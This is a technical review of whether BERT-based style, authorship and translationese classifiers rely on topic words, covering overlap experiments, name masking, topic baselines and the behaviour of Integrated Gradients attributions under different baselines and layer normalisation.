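The classifier trained without shared content fell from 94.9% to 55.3%, close to the 50% of random guessing, when content was no longer informative. The classifier trained on fully shared content scored between 85.9% and 88.6% on all six test sets. The two translations therefore differ enough in style for RoBERTa to distinguish them most of the time, but the first classifier made almost no use of the difference. It may still have learned some style. When both versions of a passage are in the test set, their content pushes the classifier towards the same answer for both, and the stylistic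 cue may be too weak to change either answer.

An ordinary test, with the same content overlap as the training data, would have ranked these classifiers in the wrong order, because accuracy on it is highest for the classifier that relies most on content and falls as the classifiers get better at style. A weak link between content and label did little harm, however. At an overlap of 0.8, a fifth of each translation's passages could still be labeled from their content alone, but the classifier did as well on fully shared content as the one trained without any such link.

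No test passage occurs in the training data, so the first classifier must have learned something more general about the content instead of memorising passages. Liu and colleagues assigned the unshared passages in sequence, so when the translations shared no passages, one probably supplied the first half of the Bible and the other the second. A classifier could then succeed by recognising which half a passage came from, perhaps from the names of kings or apostles. A classifier that did only this would score 80%, 60% and 50% on the test sets with overlaps of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The actual scores were 82.2%, 63.8% and 56.2%.

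If this explanation is right, something other than the amount of overlap causes part of the decline on the intermediate test sets. The sequence gives the translations different parts of the Bible at each level, so some passages in the first half now belong to the "wrong" translation. This also affects a comparison by Liu and colleagues, who tested the classifiers from each pair of levels on each other's test data and found that the one trained with more overlap did better by an average of 15.4 points. The drop to 55.3% is not affected, because all passages in that test set are shared.

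With three, four and five translations, the classifiers trained without shared content scored 68.8%, 55.6% and 52.1% on fully shared content. Those trained on fully shared content scored 89.3%, 80.8% and 79.2%. Random guessing would give 33%, 25% and 20%, so here even the first group had clearly learned some style. This may be because the third translation, the World English Bible, is in modern English, while the first two use forms such as "thou". A classifier that always recognised the modern translation and scored 55% on the other two would average 70%, close to the observed 68.8%. So when topic predicts the label, classifiers may still learn obvious differences in style but miss subtle ones.

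### Content inside the classifier

Liu and colleagues tested whether the classifiers still held information about content. They froze the classifiers and took the 256 numbers that each one computes for a passage just before the final layer. They then trained two linear maps, one for each translation, to bring the numbers for the two versions of each passage close together. Finally, they checked whether each passage's nearest neighbour in the other translation was the same passage.

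This worked for more than 70% of passages in the classifiers trained without shared content, but for fewer than 10% in those trained on fully shared content. The pattern was the same for two translations that none of the classifiers had seen. At the start of fine-tuning, the success rate was high for all classifiers. By the twentieth of 50 passes through the training data, it had fallen below 20% for the classifier trained on fully shared content but was still above 80% for the one trained without shared content. So RoBERTa already had the information about content from pretraining, and fine-tuning gradually removed it only where it did not help predict the label.

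Such a probe shows that information is present, but not that the classifier uses it. In the two-translation classifiers, a single direction accounts for more than 94% of the variation in the 256 numbers, and the probe may well have found the content in the small remainder. The first classifier's drop in accuracy is the evidence that it depends on content. A low success rate means only that a linear map can extract little of the content from this late layer, and earlier layers may still hold it.

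The experiment covers one model and one unusual kind of text. Its measure also treats two different passages as unrelated even if they describe the same battle, so a collection in which no two authors write the same passage always has an overlap of 0, however similar the subjects are. Researchers therefore can't use $\alpha$ to measure how strongly topic and author are linked in most authorship data.

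### The discount on frequent words

Pretraining may give topic a further advantage, because BERT seems to reduce the influence of the frequent words that are the traditional evidence of style. In each layer, an attention head computes a new vector for position $i$ by adding up transformed vectors from all positions:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight for token $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is that token's vector after a learned transformation. Researchers often treated the weight as the token's contribution. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) that the contribution also depends on the length of $f(x_j)$. If "the" and "bilbao" both have a weight of 0.1 but their vectors have lengths of 2 and 4, "bilbao" contributes twice as much.

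Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 992 excerpts from Wikipedia and compared vector length and attention weight with each word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most frequent word. The rank correlation was 0.75 for vector length and 0.06 for attention weight, so rarer words tend to have longer vectors, but their weights hardly differ. Special tokens, full stops and commas account for only a little of this, since the correlation for length was still 0.69 without them. The researchers suggest that frequent words are not very useful for the pretraining tasks.

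A BERT layer adds each token's previous vector to the output of attention, then rescales the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) included these steps in their analysis in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They found that in BERT-base, an average of only 18.8% of a token's new vector came from other tokens. This share was higher for frequent words, with a correlation of −0.54 between the share and frequency rank. A word like "bilbao" therefore keeps more of its own information than a word like "the".

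This did not hold for all sizes of BERT. The correlation was stronger in BERT-large (−0.71), close to zero in BERT-medium, and reversed in three smaller versions (0.19 to 0.42). It averaged −0.36 across 25 separately trained copies of BERT-base, so it also varies with the training run. Kobayashi and colleagues could not test RoBERTa, the model in the Bible experiment, because they could not reproduce its pretraining data to count the words.

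Neither study tested whether this discount causes BERT classifiers to neglect style, so that explanation is an inference. Both studies examined pretrained models, and fine-tuning can change all the parameters involved. A short vector can still determine a prediction if the final layer is sensitive to its direction. Function words are also very common, so their many small contributions can add up. Style also lies partly in word order and sentence structure, which a discount on single frequent words does not necessarily remove.

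*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for numerical representations of style, gives direct evidence that much of the information about a text's style survives pretraining. It averaged the token vectors from the last layer of models without fine-tuning, then trained linear classifiers on these averages to predict linguistic features of the text, leaving out features that might depend on content. Each feature had five possible levels, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The classifiers reached 57.9% with RoBERTa-large and 55.2% with BERT-large, but only 38.0% with a list of function-word frequencies.

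This, together with the 87% that RoBERTa reached on fully shared Bible passages, means that BERT-family models can probably represent style. The simpler explanation for the Bible results is that content predicted the labels better than style did. A classifier that used mostly content scored 94.9% where content was informative, several points more than was possible from style alone. It is still an open question whether these models would favour topic if both cues were equally reliable and equally easy to learn, but the discount on frequent words is one reason to suspect that they might.

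### Genre classification on unfamiliar topics

Few kinds of text exist in several styles with the same content. A more widely applicable test is to change the topic between training and testing, as Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, did for genre. They collected texts in six genres, including news reports, instructions and reviews, with one source for each genre. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, scored every text on 25 topics such as sport or health. For each topic, they fine-tuned one classifier on the texts with the highest scores and another on those with the lowest, then tested both on new texts about the topic. The table gives the average F1 scores:

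| Training texts per genre | RoBERTa-large, same topic | RoBERTa-large, other topics | BERT-large, same topic | BERT-large, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 79.5 | 49.9 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 85.1 | 68.8 |

Both models lost about 16 points on unfamiliar topics with 1,000 training texts per genre, and 25 to 30 points with fewer. The loss varied widely between topics. With the largest training set, RoBERTa's score fell only from 97.3 to 95.3 for geography, but from 92.4 to 59.4 for one of the two political topics. As an example of how such failures could arise, Roussinov and Sharoff say a model may learn to recognise lists of frequently asked questions by words like "hurricane" and "tax advice" if these subjects happen to be common in the lists it has seen.

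These losses reflect more than reliance on topic. A text about an unfamiliar subject also contains unfamiliar vocabulary, which could make any classifier less accurate. Roussinov and Sharoff also removed all numbers and punctuation to hide superficial differences between their sources. This removed some evidence of style, so their classifiers may have relied on topic more than they would have with the original texts.

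They tried to repair the classifiers with artificial training texts. For each genre, they fine-tuned T5, a model that generates text, to write a document in that genre from ten keywords. They then gave it keywords from the missing topic and added one artificial text for each original one. With 1,000 original texts per genre, this raised RoBERTa's score from 78.8 to 81.7 and BERT's from 68.8 to 71.9, recovering less than a fifth of the loss. Artificial texts generated without control over the topic hardly improved the scores. The effect again depended on the topic, as RoBERTa gained 16.8 points on software but lost 5.3 on business.

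Large language models showed a similar weakness without fine-tuning for the task. In *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024) gave the models five examples of each of two genres and asked them to classify new texts. GPT-4o was right 90.4% of the time when the examples were on the same topic as the new texts, and 68.8% when they were not. Detailed instructions to use style and structure and ignore topic raised its accuracy with different-topic examples to 76.0%. The instructions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 75.6% to 82.0%, closing most of the gap to the 84.4% it reached with same-topic examples.

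The problem persists in more recent models. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) tested whether Gemma, a language model from Google, could tell if the same person had written two texts. Gemma did substantially worse when the texts came from different genres, such as a review and a story. Training on a mixture of genres helped, and the resulting model outperformed models trained specifically for each pair of genres.

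### Training methods that reduce the reliance on topic

Many current authorship models learn from pairs of texts through contrastive training. The model turns each text into a vector, and training moves two vectors closer together if the texts have the same author and further apart if they don't. People tend to write about the same subjects repeatedly, so a model can meet this objective partly by recognising topics.

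One remedy is to mask content words during training. Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025), in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, treat the most frequent tokens as function words and mask a random selection of the others, at a rate of 20%. The selection changes from one training step to the next. They compared this with two fixed ways of masking, using RoBERTa on English texts. The scores are the percentage of cases in which the right author was among the top eight candidates:

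| Masked words in training | Kinds of text seen in training | New kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 14.6 |
| Everything except function words | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| All proper nouns | 19.1 | 13.0 |
| Random content words | 24.7 | 16.2 |

Fixed masking did worse than no masking. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between masked training texts and unmasked test texts. The mismatch may have mattered less when Brad and colleagues replaced names in fan fiction, since their largest gain was on forum posts that rarely mention such names. Random masking also leaves some content words visible at each step, so the model can still learn an author's choice between synonyms. It improved results by about two points on both familiar and new kinds of text. If the improvement came only from less reliance on topic, most of it should appear on new kinds of text, so some of it probably comes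 from the greater variety of training examples, which Kim and colleagues also mention as a benefit.

Another approach is to choose the pairs so that topic doesn't help. CISR, a model from 2022, learns from pairs of texts by the same author on different topics. StyleDistance, from 2025, uses artificial texts that separate differences in style from differences in topic. Rivera Soto and colleagues compared both with LUAR, which learns from texts by the same author without such a restriction, and with RoBERTa before any fine-tuning. One group of tasks in their benchmark was to put texts in the right order by style, in some cases with a misleading extra text on the same topic. Another was to find texts by the same author in a large collection. Higher scores are better on both:

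| Model | Ordering texts by style | Finding the author |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, no fine-tuning | 20.7 | 61.1 |
| LUAR (CRUD version) | 19.8 | 77.6 |
| CISR | 33.8 | 45.9 |
| StyleDistance | 44.0 | 49.6 |

The models with topic control are much better at ordering texts by style but worse at finding authors. Topic is probably part of the reason, because an author's subjects can help find their other texts in these collections. But the models also differ in training data and objectives, so the table can't show how much of LUAR's lead comes from topic.

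*Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses separate encoders for style and content to try to avoid this trade-off. A third component must reconstruct the original text from both outputs, so the style encoder does not need to encode the content. It also predicts whether two style vectors come from the same author and whether two content vectors concern similar subjects, and generates a written explanation for each prediction. The training pairs are deliberately difficult, with texts by one author on different topics and texts by different authors on similar topics.

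Their measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right author comes first, one half when second, and so on, here multiplied by 100. The full system scored 97.0 on Amazon reviews and 61.0 on fan fiction from the PAN competitions, compared with 93.4 and 60.1 for LUAR. After the first stage of training, before the separation of style and content, the system had scored 94.0 and 57.9. The second stage added about three points on each collection, but it also involved further training on new pairs and explanations, so the separation may not account for the whole gain. The encoders are also larger language models than BERT.

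Models designed to be robust to changes of topic and genre can still lose accuracy in a new setting. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,669 people who had each posted in at least ten subreddits, Reddit's discussion groups. It represented each author by up to seven clusters of vectors from SADIRI, a model trained to recognise authors across genres. With a random division of posts into training and test sets, the right author was among the eight most likely candidates for 75.1% of test posts. This fell to 68.4% when the test posts came from subreddits that were not in the author's training data.

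This drop of 6.7 points is a rough measure of topic's remaining influence. Subreddits also differ in audience and conventions, so people may write differently in each, which would lower the accuracy of a model that uses only style. But someone who posts about guitars in one subreddit may well mention them in another, so the 68.4% could still include some successes that depend on topic.

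## How much of a classifier's accuracy comes from the highlighted topic words?

The most complete evidence comes from the German translation classifier. Researchers ranked its tokens with IG, then masked names, and finally replaced the whole vocabulary with grammatical tags. Masking names lowered accuracy by only about three points, from 92%. This drop may understate how much the classifier relied on names, because the software that found them missed more than half of those in a test sample, and other words can give the classifier the same information as a masked name.

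### The marks of translated language

Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues had about 42,000 paragraphs, half originals and half translations. They trained on 29,580 of these and tested on 6,344. The originals and translations are all parliamentary speech, so genre does not separate them.

Researchers call the systematic differences between translations and originals "translationese". Even good translations have them, but in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, Kunilovskaya (2026) notes that even translation experts struggle to tell translations from originals. There are several hypotheses about the causes. Translators may simplify, which would lead to shorter words and a narrower vocabulary. They may overuse common word combinations, or carry over the grammar of the source language, which would change the mix of parts of speech. In *Comparing Feature-Engineering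 and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification*, Pylypenko, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2021) used 108 hand-crafted features based on these hypotheses.

Most of the features are rates or averages, which are more reliable in long texts. In *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese*, Rabinovich and Wintner (2016) used only function words to distinguish original English speeches from those translated from French, with 96.3% accuracy. But their samples had about 2,000 tokens each, while the German paragraphs average 80.

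### Hand-crafted features against BERT

On the German paragraphs, a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, reached 73.2% accuracy using the 108 features. Fine-tuned multilingual BERT reached 92.2%. To find the reason for the difference, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues swapped the inputs. The support vector machine scored 92.0% when given the vector that BERT computes at [CLS], while a BERT model given the 108 features instead of the text scored 72.8%. So the 19 points come from information that BERT extracts from the text but the 108 features don't contain. Topic could be part of that information.

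Topic may also contribute to the 73.2%. Some features measure how well a language model built from original German speeches predicts the paragraph, and such a model would probably give "Bilbao" a low probability.

Vocabulary matters more than word order here. Pylypenko and colleagues also tested fastText, a simple network that averages the vectors of words and short word sequences. It scored 90.9% on German paragraphs with translations from Spanish, while BERT scored 94.4%. But vocabulary includes function words and verb forms as well as place names, so we can't tell from this result how much of the accuracy comes from topic.

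### The tokens with the highest scores

The table groups some of the top 20 tokens for each label by kind, with their average IG scores:

| Kind of token | Towards "translation" | Towards "original" |
|---|---|---|
| Places | nicaragua (0.55), bilbao (0.53), colombia (0.51) | ##wald (0.25), stuttgart (0.22) |
| Other subject words | virus (0.63), oecd (0.49), clinton (0.45) | orange (0.27), soja (0.21) |
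| Past-tense verbs | entstand (0.70), sagte (0.58), entdeckte (0.57), verfugte (0.53), erklarte (0.45) | none |
| Punctuation | semicolon (0.46) | bullet point (0.36) |
| Unclear | inti (0.60), bol (0.51), nis (0.51) | ria (0.34), ##lk (0.33), sak (0.30) |

The place names are clearly topic words. Words such as "virus" and "soja" ("soya") probably are too, because Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues suggest they belong to debates that occur mainly in one half of the data. The unclear tokens are mostly fragments, some of which may also come from names. For example, "bol" could be the start of a word about Bolivia.

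The five verbs, which include "sagte" ("said") and "erklärte" ("explained"), may be markers of style. German speakers usually talk about the past with a compound form, such as "hat gesagt", and use "sagte" more in writing. Translators who worked from transcripts may have preferred the written form. But "entdeckte" ("discovered") could also be a clue to the topic, and we can't tell from its score whether its tense or its meaning mattered.

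The semicolon could be a trace of Spanish punctuation that translators kept, or an accident of the data. The bullet point is more likely a formatting artefact, and so a shortcut unrelated to topic. Both were also among the top tokens of a second model, which was trained to predict the 108 features before fine-tuning and was not pretrained on Wikipedia. That model's top tokens also included "spanien", "barcelona" and "spanischen", so the high scores for Spanish places are not limited to one training run or one kind of pretraining.

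### The topic floor

Borah and colleagues looked for a way to estimate how well topic predicts the labels without deciding in advance which words are topic words. They used topic models to assign one topic to each paragraph. If topic $k$ contains $o_k$ originals and $t_k$ translations, its alignment with the labels is

$$a_k = \frac{\max(o_k,\ t_k)}{o_k + t_k}$$

The average over all topics, weighted by their size, is

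$$A = \frac{1}{M}\sum_k \max(o_k,\ t_k)$$

where $M$ is the total number of paragraphs. This is the accuracy of someone who knows only a paragraph's topic and always guesses the more common label for that topic. With two equally common labels, it ranges from 0.5 to 1.

In this invented example, there are 100 paragraphs on three topics:

| Topic | Originals | Translations | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
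| Fisheries | 10 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Budget | 25 | 15 | 0.625 |
| Environment | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |

The larger numbers add up to $30 + 25 + 15 = 70$, so $A$ is 0.70.

For the real paragraphs, $A$ was between 0.55 and 0.62. Borah and colleagues tried one topic model with 2 to 500 topics and got the best results, just under 0.62, with 10 to 30. A second model, BERTopic, which sets the number of topics automatically, produced 207 and reached 0.62. The researchers call 0.62 the "topic floor" and recommend it instead of 0.5 as the baseline for these data, since a classifier that scores 62% may have learned only topic.

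Borah and colleagues also describe 0.62 as an upper bound on how well topic can predict the labels, but this is doubtful because a topic model reduces a paragraph to one broad subject, while BERT can use every word. Suppose that in the example all 15 translations about the budget mention Madrid and none of the originals do. A classifier could then label all 40 budget paragraphs correctly from that place name alone, but the formula counts only 25 as correct. This matters for the real data because they found little sign of geographical topics in their first topic model, although BERTopic did produce some, including one about Cuba.

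Other errors go in the opposite direction. Dividing the 42,000 paragraphs into 207 equal groups at random would give an average of about 0.53 from chance imbalances alone. Borah and colleagues also point out that some topics may reflect real marks of translation, such as verb forms.

### Masking names

Borah and colleagues then used a name recogniser, a BERT model trained to find named entities, and replaced each name it found with a tag for a place, a person or an organisation. They fine-tuned one classifier on the original texts and one on the masked texts, and tested each on both versions:

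| Training texts | Test texts | Accuracy | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 92% | The ordinary accuracy |
| Original | Masked | 90% | What the original classifier can do without the names |
| Masked | Masked | 89% | What a classifier can learn without the names |
| Masked | Original | 89% | Whether names help or confuse the retrained classifier |

Before rounding, the losses were between 2.6 and 3.2 points, so the three lower results are almost the same. Borah and colleagues conclude that names account for a small part of BERT's performance. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so a three-point loss is about 7% of the classifier's gain over guessing.

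Only the second row concerns the classifier whose highlights raised the suspicion. Its training data didn't contain the tags, so some of its drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input. The third row avoids this problem but describes a different classifier, which may have learned to use other words in place of the names. It lost about as much accuracy as the original classifier, so there is little sign that those words were better substitutes. The confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test paragraphs, and a second training run could give slightly different results.

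After masking, IG's top 20 tokens for "translation" no longer contained any Spanish place names, and the number of past-tense verbs rose from five to ten, with "besuchte" ("visited") and "entdeckte" ("discovered") ranked highest. Borah and colleagues take this as evidence that the retrained classifier is closer to real translationese. Part of the change is automatic, though, because other words move up when names drop out of a list of 20. The average score of "entdeckte" rose only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.60.

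The list for "original" looks less reassuring. Masking had not removed the bullet point, a formatting artefact that came first with 0.83, or the place name "alpen" ("Alps"), which came second with 0.69. The top 20 also included "stahl" ("steel").

### Parts of speech without words

In a more radical experiment, Borah and colleagues replaced every word with its part of speech, so that "ein Antrag" ("a motion") became "article noun". BERT's ordinary pretraining helps little with such texts, so they pretrained a smaller, six-layer BERT on the tags of 1.5 million sentences from German Wikipedia before fine-tuning it on the tagged paragraphs. This classifier was right 78% of the time, or 77% with a coarser set of tags.

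Grammar alone therefore gives accuracy 28 points higher than guessing, with hardly any information about topic. (The tags do distinguish proper nouns from other nouns, so the classifier could tell how many names a paragraph contained.) Grammar alone also gives about five points more than the 108 hand-crafted features, so at least some of BERT's advantage over those features could come from grammatical patterns they miss.

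On the tagged texts, IG gave the highest average scores for "translation" to postpositions (0.32), which are like prepositions but follow the noun, and to relative pronouns (0.19). Adverbs (0.21) and sentence-final punctuation (0.12) counted towards "original". Pylypenko and colleagues had also found that the rates of adverbs and adpositions (prepositions and postpositions) correlated with the predictions of several classifiers. These tags are plausible marks of style, and they could not have appeared in the earlier lists, where each word had its own score.

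The 78% shows what a classifier can learn from grammar when nothing else is available, just as the 87% on fully shared Bible passages did for RoBERTa. It doesn't show that the original classifier used grammar to that extent.

### Reasons to doubt that names matter so little

The name recogniser was the best of seven that Borah and colleagues compared, but it found only 42% of the names in 800 hand-annotated sentences from the same parliament. If the loss of accuracy grew in proportion to the number of masked names, masking all of them would lower accuracy by about seven points instead of three. The real loss could be higher, because one remaining name may be enough for the classifier to identify the class. If the recogniser misses names independently of one another, it would mask both names in only 18% of paragraphs that mention Bilbao and Madrid. But no Spanish places appear in the new IG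 list, which suggests that the recogniser caught many of the names that mattered most.

In the sample, 35% of the words or phrases the recogniser marked as names were not names. Borah and colleagues also report a surprisingly high total of 202,036 names in the 29,580 training paragraphs. That is nearly seven per paragraph, whereas the hand-annotated sample has about one for every two sentences. They may have counted each part of a name separately. If the recogniser instead masked many ordinary words, some of the three-point loss is unrelated to names.

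Names are also only part of topic. Masking places, people and organisations leaves "virus", "soja" and probably "spanischen" ("Spanish"), which reveals almost as much as the country's name. The tags still show that a paragraph mentions a place, which could help the classifier if translations mention places more often.

These leftovers matter because a model can substitute one cue for another. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) give the example of a film review that contains both "great" and "liked". A model may rely on "great", but if that word is masked and the model is retrained, it can stay accurate by using "liked". They therefore recompute the scores after each retraining, mask the newly highlighted words too, and repeat. Borah and colleagues stopped after the first round; a second would mask "alpen", "stahl" and the bullet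 point in the German paragraphs.

Removing one shortcut can strengthen others. *MiMu* (2025), a paper about Transformers that learn several shortcuts at once, cites research on images that found this effect. The bullet point's average score rose from 0.36 to 0.83 after names were masked, which is consistent with the effect, although average scores from two separately trained classifiers are not strictly comparable.

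### Translations from another language

One could also test the classifier, without masking, on data where Spanish place names are useless. Pylypenko and colleagues took the BERT classifier that had scored 94.4% on German translations from Spanish and tested it on German translations from English, where it scored 76.6%. This loss of almost 18 points is much larger than the three points lost through masking, but it combines several effects. Spanish grammar leaves different traces from English grammar, so a classifier that had learned only real marks of translation would also do worse. And because the originals in both test sets are German speeches, German place names may still have helped.

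Accuracy can also fall sharply on a new collection of texts when the classifier can't rely on topic words. Rabinovich and Wintner trained a classifier on function words in the European Parliament collection, so it had no access to names or other content words. It scored 60.8% on the Canadian collection, although both consist of parliamentary speeches in English. In *Translationese-index*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a large language model translate each English passage into Chinese twice, once literally and once idiomatically. Both classes therefore had the same content, and topic could not predict the label in training. An XLM-RoBERTa classifier trained on passages from *Oliver Twist* distinguished the two versions with 95.0% accuracy on other passages from the novel. It scored 82.1% on modern news, blogs and similar texts, and only 56.8% on German translations.

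### High scores and small losses

A word can have a high average IG score and still matter little for accuracy if it is rare. If "bilbao" occurred in ten of the 6,344 test paragraphs and masking it reversed the decision on all ten, accuracy would change by at most 0.16 points. Masking a word can also have a large effect on the output without changing accuracy. If masking a name lowers the probability of the correct label, "translation", from 99% to 60%, the classifier's answer is still correct.

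Sizov, España-Bonet and colleagues (2024) tested more directly how much the highlighted words contribute in *Analysing Translation Artifacts*. They used single sentences from the same parliamentary corpus, on which an XLM-RoBERTa classifier recognised human translations with 79% accuracy. They reduced each training sentence to the words with the highest IG scores, trained new classifiers on these fragments and tested them on complete sentences. Accuracy was 51% with one word per training sentence, 56% with three and 57% with five, where guessing would give 50%.

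Classifiers trained on fragments may do badly on complete sentences, whichever words the fragments contain. But this mismatch can't explain all of IG's poor result, because accuracy was 64 to 66% under the same conditions when Sizov and colleagues chose the words by deleting one at a time and measuring the change in the prediction. The top-scoring words contained some information about the label, but far too little to account for the 79%.

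There may be no single correct figure for topic's share of the accuracy. In the German paragraphs, fastText gained about 41 points over guessing, mainly from vocabulary, and the tag classifier gained 28 from grammar. These gains add up to more than the 42 to 44 points that BERT gained from the full text, because verb forms and function words belong to both vocabulary and grammar, and because many paragraphs contain enough evidence of either kind to be classified by it alone. Vocabulary seems to account for 14 of BERT's points if one removes it first, but for nearly all of them if one starts with a classifier based on vocabulary. The loss from masking names likewise depends on what else remains in the text.

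It is also unclear how much of newer encoders' accuracy comes from topic. Kunilovskaya found that versions of DeBERTa and DistilBERT could identify translations between English and German with over 96% accuracy on whole documents, while classifiers based on grammatical and other structural features had F1 scores of 74 to 84%. Kunilovskaya still chose the structural features to measure translationese, citing Borah and colleagues' finding that neural classifiers may use signals unrelated to translation. The encoders' higher accuracy may come partly from topic and partly from grammatical patterns that the chosen features do not capture.

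## Do the baseline and the path make Integrated Gradients favour some words over others?

They can, because a token's score depends on how far its embedding lies from the baseline as well as on how strongly the classifier responds to it. In the IG formula, this distance is the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in front of the integral. Summed over the 768 dimensions, the score is

$$A_t = \lVert x_t - x'_t \rVert \, \lVert \bar g_t \rVert \cos\theta_t$$

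where $\bar g_t$ is the token's average gradient along the path and $\theta_t$ is the angle between this gradient and the line from the baseline to the token. If names and other topic words lie further from the baseline than function words do, they get higher scores for the same gradient and angle.

### Rare words and long embeddings

With a baseline of zeros, the distance is simply the length of the embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zeros for text because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zeros are the limiting case of a word that doesn't matter. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, measured the length of BERT's word embeddings and their distance from their three nearest neighbours:

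| Frequency rank in Wikipedia | Average length | Average distance to nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Beyond 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 |

With equal gradients and angles, a word from the rarest group would score about 1.5 times as high as one of the 100 most frequent words ($1.45/0.95 = 1.53$). This would add to the discount that BERT's attention seems to apply to frequent words, which comes from the model rather than from IG. Most of the 100 most frequent English words are function words, which are traditionally used as evidence of style, so the argument for a zero baseline is weakest for a style classifier.

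But a higher score for a longer embedding is not necessarily wrong. Suppose a model adds up one number per word, 0.95 for "the" and 1.45 for "bilbao", so its output is 2.40. With a baseline of zeros, IG gives each word exactly what it adds, 0.95 and 1.45. With the average of the two numbers, 1.20, as the baseline for both words, IG gives −0.25 and 0.25. Completeness holds in both cases, because the output at the second baseline is also 2.40 and the two scores add up to 0. A baseline of zeros means comparing each word with no input, while the mean means comparing it with an average word, so "the" counts as evidence for the label with the first baseline and against it with the second.

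The factor of 1.5 is derived from average lengths, because Li and colleagues did not compute attributions. A direct test would compare the attributions of frequent and rare words that have the same effect on a classifier. The published baseline comparisons discussed below evaluate whole rankings of words and do not separate frequent words from rare ones.

There is also some evidence of the opposite pattern. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, examined the vectors from multilingual BERT's last layer for 500 Wikipedia sentences each in English, Spanish and Arabic. Rare words lay near the origin and frequent words far from it. This doesn't contradict the table, because these vectors come after twelve layers of mixing, whereas researchers usually compute IG at the embeddings. The evidence is also a two-dimensional plot, and researchers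 usually centre the data before making such plots, so the origin may be the average vector rather than zero. Still, the lengths in the table may not carry over to another model or layer. The translation classifier that highlighted "bilbao" was built on multilingual BERT and used a [PAD] baseline, so the factor of 1.5 does not apply to it directly.

### Layer normalisation and flat paths

The assumption of equal gradients is doubtful too, because BERT normalises every token's vector before the first layer. It adds up the word, position and segment embeddings, subtracts the mean $\bar x$ of the 768 numbers from each of them, and divides by their standard deviation:

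$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and is only $10^{-12}$ in BERT. The learned rescaling that follows doesn't affect the argument. Doubling every number in $x$ doubles both the numerator and, very nearly, the denominator, so the result stays almost exactly the same.

Suppose that two word embeddings point in the same direction, that one is 1.5 times as long as the other, and that BERT normalised them without adding anything. The normalised vectors would be identical, so two texts, each consisting of only one of these words, would get the same output. By completeness, the two words would then get the same exact score. The longer vector's gradients would be 1.5 times smaller, which would compensate for its length.

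In BERT, this compensation is only partial because the position and segment embeddings do not grow with the word embedding, so a longer word embedding makes up more of the sum. If the other two had a combined length of 1 and were at right angles to the word embedding, the component in the word's direction would be 0.69 of the total length for a frequent word and 0.82 for a rare one. The rare word's advantage would then be a factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.5.

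Normalisation can also make the scores themselves almost vanish. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, analysed gradient × input, a simpler method that multiplies each input number by its gradient at the input. The sum of these products over a vector is the rate at which the output changes when the whole vector grows in proportion. Since normalisation cancels the effect of such growth, the sum is close to zero. If $R(x_i)$ and $R(y_i)$ are the products before and after normalisation, then

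$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)} \sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, only 1% of the total would remain, and with BERT's $\varepsilon$ almost nothing remains. BERT normalises each token separately, so this happens to every token's score if one computes gradient × input just before the normalisation. The 768 products can still be large, but they cancel out.

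Ali and colleagues propose treating the divisor in the normalisation as a constant when computing gradients. They do the same with the attention weights, which also distort the total. Gradient × input then keeps its total through both steps. However, the result depends on how the network's builders divided the computation into steps, which violates implementation invariance.

IG avoids the problem in theory but can run into it in practice. When the whole vector grows from zero, its normalised version reaches almost its final value within a tiny first stretch of the path and hardly changes after that. An exact integral includes this stretch, but an approximation with evenly spaced points can miss it. The function

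$$g(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{10^{-6} + \alpha^2}}$$

behaves in the same way. It rises from 0 to almost 1 and has already reached 0.995 at $\alpha = 0.01$. The usual approximation gives a total change of about 0.012 with 100 points and 0.51 with 1,000. *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on attribution in Transformers that process images, proves that for layer normalisation with a zero baseline and any fixed number of points, the approximated scores tend to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

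How much of this affects a BERT classifier depends on where the researcher attaches IG:

- At the word embeddings alone, the position and segment embeddings keep their full strength along the whole path. The sum gradually changes direction instead of just growing, so normalisation does not flatten the path.
- At the sum of the three embeddings, before normalisation, a path from zeros is flat almost everywhere.
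- After the normalisation, all tokens have vectors of similar length, which removes most of the advantage of rare words. Each layer normalises again, so parts of the path may still be flat. But constants that the layer adds to its vectors prevent it from being a case of pure growth.

A paper that reports only "IG with a zero baseline" leaves open which of these applies.

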